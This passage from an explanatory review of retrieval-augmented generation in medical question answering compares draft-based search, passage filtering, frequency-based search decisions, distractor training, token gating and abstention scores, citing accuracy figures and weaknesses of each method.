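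Prompting LLaMA3-Med42 to reason step by step before answering worked about as well as the study's best retrieval setup. The model scored 59.7% with this prompt and no passages, while the retrieval setup, which used a medical embedding model, scored 60.5%. The difference is ten correct answers, which could easily be chance. The step-by-step reasoning was slow, though, taking 3,154 seconds.

When the model reasoned step by step, basic retrieval lowered its accuracy from 59.7% to 57.1%. Rewriting the queries and reranking the results raised it to 60.3%, so better retrieval in this setting mainly removed the harm that basic retrieval had done.

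### Searching with a draft answer, then filtering

Kim and colleagues designed their improved pipeline around the failures that their experts had found. It works as follows:

1. The generator answers the question without passages and explains its reasoning.
2. The system removes any references from this draft and searches with the rest of it, instead of with the question.
3. A filter reads each of the top 256 passages and decides whether it contains supporting evidence.
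4. The system keeps the highest-ranked passages that pass, up to a maximum of k. If none pass, it keeps none.
5. The generator answers the original question with whatever passages remain.

In the ALS case, a draft that reasons its way to the diagnosis would give the search distinctive terms that the question lacks.

The filter is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,200 expert labels, one for each of the 16 passages retrieved for each of 200 questions. In cross-validation, it reached an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the same model without fine-tuning and 0.44 for GPT-4o. If 22 of 100 passages were relevant and the filter's precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.62 would mean that it kept about 22 passages, 14 of them relevant. The prompt would then contain far fewer irrelevant passages, but it would also lose eight relevant ones, more than a third of the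 total.

Kim and colleagues tested the pipeline with k = 32 on the five multiple-choice sets where ordinary retrieval had lowered six of nine models' scores.

| Model | No retrieval | Improved pipeline | Change | Gain over ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 60.5% | +6.6 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 68.6% | +2.6 | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 73.3% | +3.1 | 3.4 |
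| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 72.0% | +0.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 73.3% | +1.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 76.2% | +0.5 | 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 77.8% | +1.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 77.2% | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 81.5% | −1.0 | 1.6 |

The pipeline beat ordinary retrieval for every model, but the two strongest models still did slightly better with no passages. GPT-5.4's remaining loss could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.3 to 0.3 points). On the JAMA cases, the pipeline raised the scores of both Llama models and GPT-4o by 2.0 to 5.0 points, but GPT-5.4 again ended below its baseline, this time by 1.0 point.

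Kim and colleagues also tested the two changes separately, again with k = 32. These are the differences from no retrieval, in percentage points:

| Setup | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | +2.1 | +0.7 |
| Filter only | +3.9 | +1.0 |
| Search with the draft only | +4.8 | +2.4 |
| Both | +6.6 | +2.6 |

Searching with the draft helped both models more than filtering did. For the larger model, adding the filter to the draft-based search gained only 0.2 points on average. On MMLU-Pro, it lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 75.4%, below the 77.5% the model scored alone. Perhaps the filter discarded evidence that a strong model could have used.

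In the depth sweep, which covered the same two models, the pipeline beat ordinary retrieval at every k from 1 to 64, and its advantage over no retrieval generally grew with k. At k = 64, however, ordinary retrieval puts 64 passages in the prompt, while the pipeline includes up to 64 that have passed the filter, and may include far fewer for many questions. The result suggests that additional passages can keep helping if they are filtered first, but it doesn't show that the models could perform well with 64 unfiltered ones.

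A draft can also send the search in the wrong direction. In one pediatric case, the draft gave parvovirus B19 infection as the likely diagnosis, so the search returned passages about that and none about the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. Passages retrieved this way tend to agree with the draft, which protects right answers but makes wrong ones harder to correct. Kim and colleagues report only net changes, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from passages that confirm the draft.

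Experts then checked the evidence for 27 JAMA cases. The improved pipeline raised the share of relevant passages among the top eight from 41.7% to 53.7%. However, six cases had no relevant passage, compared with five under ordinary retrieval, and more than a third of the passages the model cited were still irrelevant. In a separate test on 40 dermatology records, the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases whether it used no retrieval, ordinary retrieval or the improved pipeline.

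A filter can discard relevant evidence, as happened in another medical system. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searched images of 350,000 journal pages, which kept tables and figures intact. A language model read summaries of the top 2,000 pages and kept 100. On MedQA, the 2,000 pages contained 89.4% of the relevant evidence, but the 100 pages contained only 72.4%. The generator then read the best pages and either answered or wrote a new query, for up to three rounds.

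The complete system averaged 78.6% on four question sets, compared with 72.8% for the same model without retrieval. Repeated searching contributed 1.5 points of this, and carrying notes from one round to the next added another 1.0. All figures come from a single run. One researcher sorted the remaining MedQA errors by cause:

| Cause of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| No relevant page among the 100 that reached the generator's shortlist | 35.9% |
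| The generator misread a relevant page | 29.5% |
| The filter dropped a relevant page | 19.7% |
| A new query drifted off the topic | 14.9% |

The filter and the drifting queries, both of which the researchers had added to improve retrieval, together caused about a third of these errors.

### Deciding whether to search

That system needed only one round of searching for 61% of questions, and some questions need none. A system that could recognize questions that need no search would save time and avoid spoiling answers the model already has right. This is difficult because neither the similarity scores in Ren's test nor a model's own confidence was a reliable guide.

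Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, used word counts from training data instead. They reasoned that a model is likely to know little about names that rarely appeared in its training, and that it has no basis for linking two names that never appeared together. Their main tests used OLMo-2, a family of models whose training text, about 4 trillion tokens, is public. The method makes two checks:

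search before answering if: average frequency of the names in the question < 1,000

search after a sentence if: lowest co-occurrence count among its claims < 1

A small model extracts each claim as two names and a relation, such as a film and a person linked by "directed by". The co-occurrence count is the number of training passages of about 1,000 tokens that contain both names. If the count is zero, the system searches for the first name and the relation, retrieves three documents and has the model rewrite the sentence. The total therefore varies by question, with three documents for each doubtful sentence and none if no sentence is doubtful.

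On 1,000 general-knowledge questions that require several facts, OLMo-2-7B gave the exact answer to 20.1% without retrieval and 23.7% with one search per question. With only the check before answering, it averaged 0.76 searches per question and scored 27.6%, so skipping about a quarter of the searches improved its score. With both checks, it averaged 2.61 searches and scored 32.7%.

Min and colleagues' medical result is harder to interpret. On PubMedQA, their method raised accuracy from 55.2% to 66.4% with 0.93 searches per question, while searching after every sentence took 5.74 searches and reached 61.1%. But they didn't test searching exactly once per question. Since their method searched almost that often, most of the gain could come from retrieval itself rather than from choosing when to use it. A model that always answered "yes" would also score 55.2% on the labelled questions, the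 same as the starting score.

The counts have other weaknesses in medicine. Averaging them can obscure the fact that one name is rare. If a rare gene appears 200 times and "cancer" a million times, the average is over 500,000, so the system doesn't search. The co-occurrence check would probably miss the wrong answer in the ALS case too, because many texts mention both ALS and SMN1, if only to distinguish two diseases that affect the same nerve cells. Knowledge of a frequently mentioned topic can also be out of date, as the outdated advice on chronic fatigue syndrome shows.

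Synonyms cause the opposite error because the counts depend on exact wording. Two related terms can appear never to co-occur if the training texts use other names for them. Min and colleagues consider this acceptable because the resulting unnecessary search adds little more than time. But if irrelevant passages easily mislead the model, the search can also lead it to answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right.

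### Training the generator to ignore distractors

Developers can also leave the search as it is and change how the generator uses the retrieved passages. Prompting takes the fewest resources. With Rahat and colleagues' few-shot prompt, accuracy rose instead of falling as the number of retrieved passages increased, though the model may mainly have learned to answer in one word. Training goes further because it can expose the model to thousands of imperfect sets of passages.

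*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version of this. Each training example contains a question, several documents and an answer that reasons step by step and quotes the relevant document. An example based on the ALS case might include passages on stroke, compressed nerves and spinal muscular atrophy, plus one that links inherited ALS to SOD1. The target answer would quote the sentence about SOD1 and end with "mutation in SOD1".

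Training uses the ordinary fine-tuning objective, with the passages added to the input. The answer the model has to predict depends on one passage, so the model should learn to rely less on the others. The paper reports consistent improvements on PubMedQA, the multi-step questions of HotpotQA and a set of programming tasks.

According to *A Comparison of LLM Finetuning Methods & Evaluation Metrics with Travel Chatbot* (2024), some training examples contain only distractors, so the model has to answer from what it has already learned. That should help with the omissions Kim and colleagues observed, in which Llama-3.1-8B left out facts it had learned because the passages didn't mention them. It could also train the model to guess when it should decline to answer.

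The choice of distractors in training matters. *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used four distractors per question. Where a dataset supplied only one document per question, the researchers took the distractors at random from other questions. A passage about a different subject is easy to ignore, so training on such passages may not prepare a model for the hard distractors that a retriever ranks near the top. A more realistic method is to train on whatever the retriever returns. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) did this for nuclear reactor operator exams, using the same retriever, number of passages and prompt layout in training as in testing.

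Training data should include prompts with as many passages as the generator will receive in use. The small generator that Killingback and colleagues trained with one to three passages lost accuracy when it received four or five.

*RARE* (2025) applies a related idea to medical multiple-choice questions by training a model on worked solutions that reason with the retrieved documents. The paper compares this model with one trained on solutions written without documents and given documents only during testing. The study by Hassan and colleagues lacks this comparison. If both models have seen the same questions, a difference between them is more likely to reflect skill in using evidence than extra medical knowledge or practice with the answer format.

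### Filtering inside the model

Instead of accepting or rejecting a whole passage, a system can decide how much each token should count. Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, kept the retrieved text out of the prompt. A separate encoder turns every retrieved token into a vector, and a small gate compares each vector with the generator's internal state:

gateⱼ = σ(w · [cⱼ ; h] + a)

new h = h + α × normalised sum of (positionⱼ × gateⱼ × cⱼ)

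Here cⱼ is the vector for token j, h is the generator's state at the last token of its input, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training sets w, a, α and a weight for each position in the retrieved text. It also penalizes open gates slightly, to reduce how much unnecessary information they let through. The generator's own weights stay fixed.

Unlike attention weights, the gates don't have to add up to 1, so several useful tokens can all have gates near 1. But the system normalises the sum before adding it to h, so many irrelevant tokens could still outweigh a few relevant ones unless the gates on the irrelevant tokens are close to 0.

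Chen, Ke and colleagues trained the gate on 150,000 general examples and no medical ones, then tested it on five medical question sets. It used three chunks of up to 256 tokens from Wikipedia. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | No retrieval | Passages in the prompt | ReFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.88% | 30.87% | 32.29% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.82% | 48.33% | 51.13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.24% | 60.11% | 61.65% |
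| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.02% | 69.05% | 70.01% |

ReFilter scored 1.0 to 2.8 points higher than placing the passages in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-14B on MedQA, the difference was about two questions out of 1,273. Some of the gain may come from ReFilter's training on questions and answers, because the models that read passages in the prompt had no comparable training.

The evidence that ReFilter copes better with a larger k comes from general questions. In a noise test that also used general questions, the researchers replaced a third or two thirds of the retrieved text with irrelevant medical text from Wikipedia. ReFilter lost the least accuracy, but medical text is easy to recognize as irrelevant when the question is about, say, a film director. The test doesn't show whether the gate could distinguish a passage on SOD1 from one on SMN1. ReFilter also needs access to the model's internal states,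 so developers can't add it to a model available only through an online service.

### Declining to answer

When contradictory or false passages reach the generator in spite of all this, the system can still withhold the answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* tests a score for deciding when to do so:

score = (1 − α) × confidence − α × risk

Confidence is the probability of the chosen answer. Risk is the estimated probability that the model is wrong despite having confidence above 0.7. A simple classifier called the detector estimates risk from the model's output probabilities and embeddings of the question and the pages. The researchers set α to 0.5.

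Suppose a model answers one question with a confidence of 0.98 and a risk of 0.80, and another with a confidence of 0.75 and a risk of 0.10. Their combined scores are 0.09 and 0.33, so the second answer ranks higher, although ranking by confidence alone would favor the first. The system then answers only the questions with the highest scores.

The researchers used the HealthContradict questions and six models, and chose the cutoffs on training data so that a system would answer about 75%, 50% or 25% of the questions. These are the average accuracies on the questions it answered:

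| Target share answered | Incorrect page only: confidence | Incorrect page only: combined score | Incorrect page first: confidence | Incorrect page first: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 40.4% | 60.8% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| 25% | 39.2% | 72.6% | 79.7% | 94.1% |

The combined score improved accuracy at the three levels by 7.2, 20.4 and 33.4 points with only the incorrect page, and by 3.6, 10.4 and 14.4 points when the correct page followed it.

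Models didn't always answer the same number of questions under the two methods. At the 25% target with only the incorrect page, they answered 22.1% with the combined score and 38.5% with confidence alone, partly because some models gave so many answers almost the same high confidence that no cutoff could separate them. This difference explains little of the gain. Among models whose two shares were within about three points of each other, the average gains at the 25% target were still about 33 and 13 points.

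A bigger problem is that the researchers trained a separate detector for each condition, so the detector for the "incorrect page only" condition was trained only on cases with an incorrect page. In real use, the condition is unknown. If the only page were known to be incorrect, a system could reverse the model's answer each time. It would then answer every question with 57.5% accuracy, which is better than the combined score achieved while declining a quarter of them.

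The researchers also trained the detector to recognize a drop in confidence from its level with the correct page alone, but this version identified errors much less well. With only the incorrect page, it ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 46.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the original detector. These tests have not shown that one detector can handle a realistic mixture of good, bad and conflicting pages.

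The test may also have been too easy. HealthContradict uses each question in many items, and the researchers don't mention keeping items about the same question together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, most test questions would also appear in the training data, paired with other pages. Because the detector's input includes an embedding of the question, it could partly learn which questions a model tends to get wrong.

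Even with these advantages, when the system had an incorrect page, it answered about a fifth of the questions and got only 72.6% of those right. With no page, the same models averaged 82.4% on all the questions. Setting the doubtful page aside and answering again may be better than declining when the model could answer the question alone, but declining is clearly safer when the question is about a patient's record, which the model knows nothing about.

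### How to test a new system

A developer can find out which of these remedies a system needs by running the same questions under a few conditions:

1. Collect questions like those the system will face. Use some of them to choose k, the prompt and any filter, and keep the rest for the final test.
2. Run the model without passages, using the same instructions and token limit as in every later run.
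3. Run the retrieval system at several depths, for example k = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.
4. Replace the search results with a passage that an expert has confirmed contains the answer.
5. Add a passage that contradicts it, and test both orders.
6. In every run, count correct, wrong, unreadable and refused answers separately. Also count how many of the model's original answers the passages corrected and how many they spoiled.

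The last two counts show whether the test is large enough. The standard error of the change in accuracy is roughly:

√(answers corrected + answers spoiled) ÷ number of questions

If passages change 100 out of 500 answers from right to wrong or the reverse, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 2 points, so the 95% margin is about ±4 points. A loss of 2 points, which would be typical for a strong model, could go unnoticed. With 2,000 questions and the same rate of change, the margin is about ±2 points.

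Here are invented results for 1,000 questions:

| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Unreadable | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 620 | 340 | 10 | 30 |
| k = 1 | 650 | 300 | 10 | 40 |
| k = 5 | 660 | 290 | 20 | 30 |
| k = 20 | 590 | 280 | 90 | 40 |
| Confirmed passage | 860 | 110 | 10 | 20 |
| Confirmed and contradictory passages | 700 | 270 | 10 | 20 |

Going from 5 passages to 20 reduces the number of correct answers by 70, but the number of wrong answers also falls. Almost all of the loss comes from unreadable output, so the developer should fix the prompt or the answer format before buying a better retriever. Supplying the confirmed passage gives 200 more correct answers than retrieving 5 passages, so better queries or reranking could help a great deal. The contradictory passage turns 160 correct answers into wrong ones. To prevent this, the developer would need more reliable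 sources or a way to detect the conflict.

Kim and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison between retrieval and no retrieval whenever the model, the retriever, the collection or the intended use changes. Their results on the JAMA cases show why. The improved pipeline made both Llama models more accurate when it searched the full collection, but less accurate when it searched only Wikipedia or only textbooks and guidelines.
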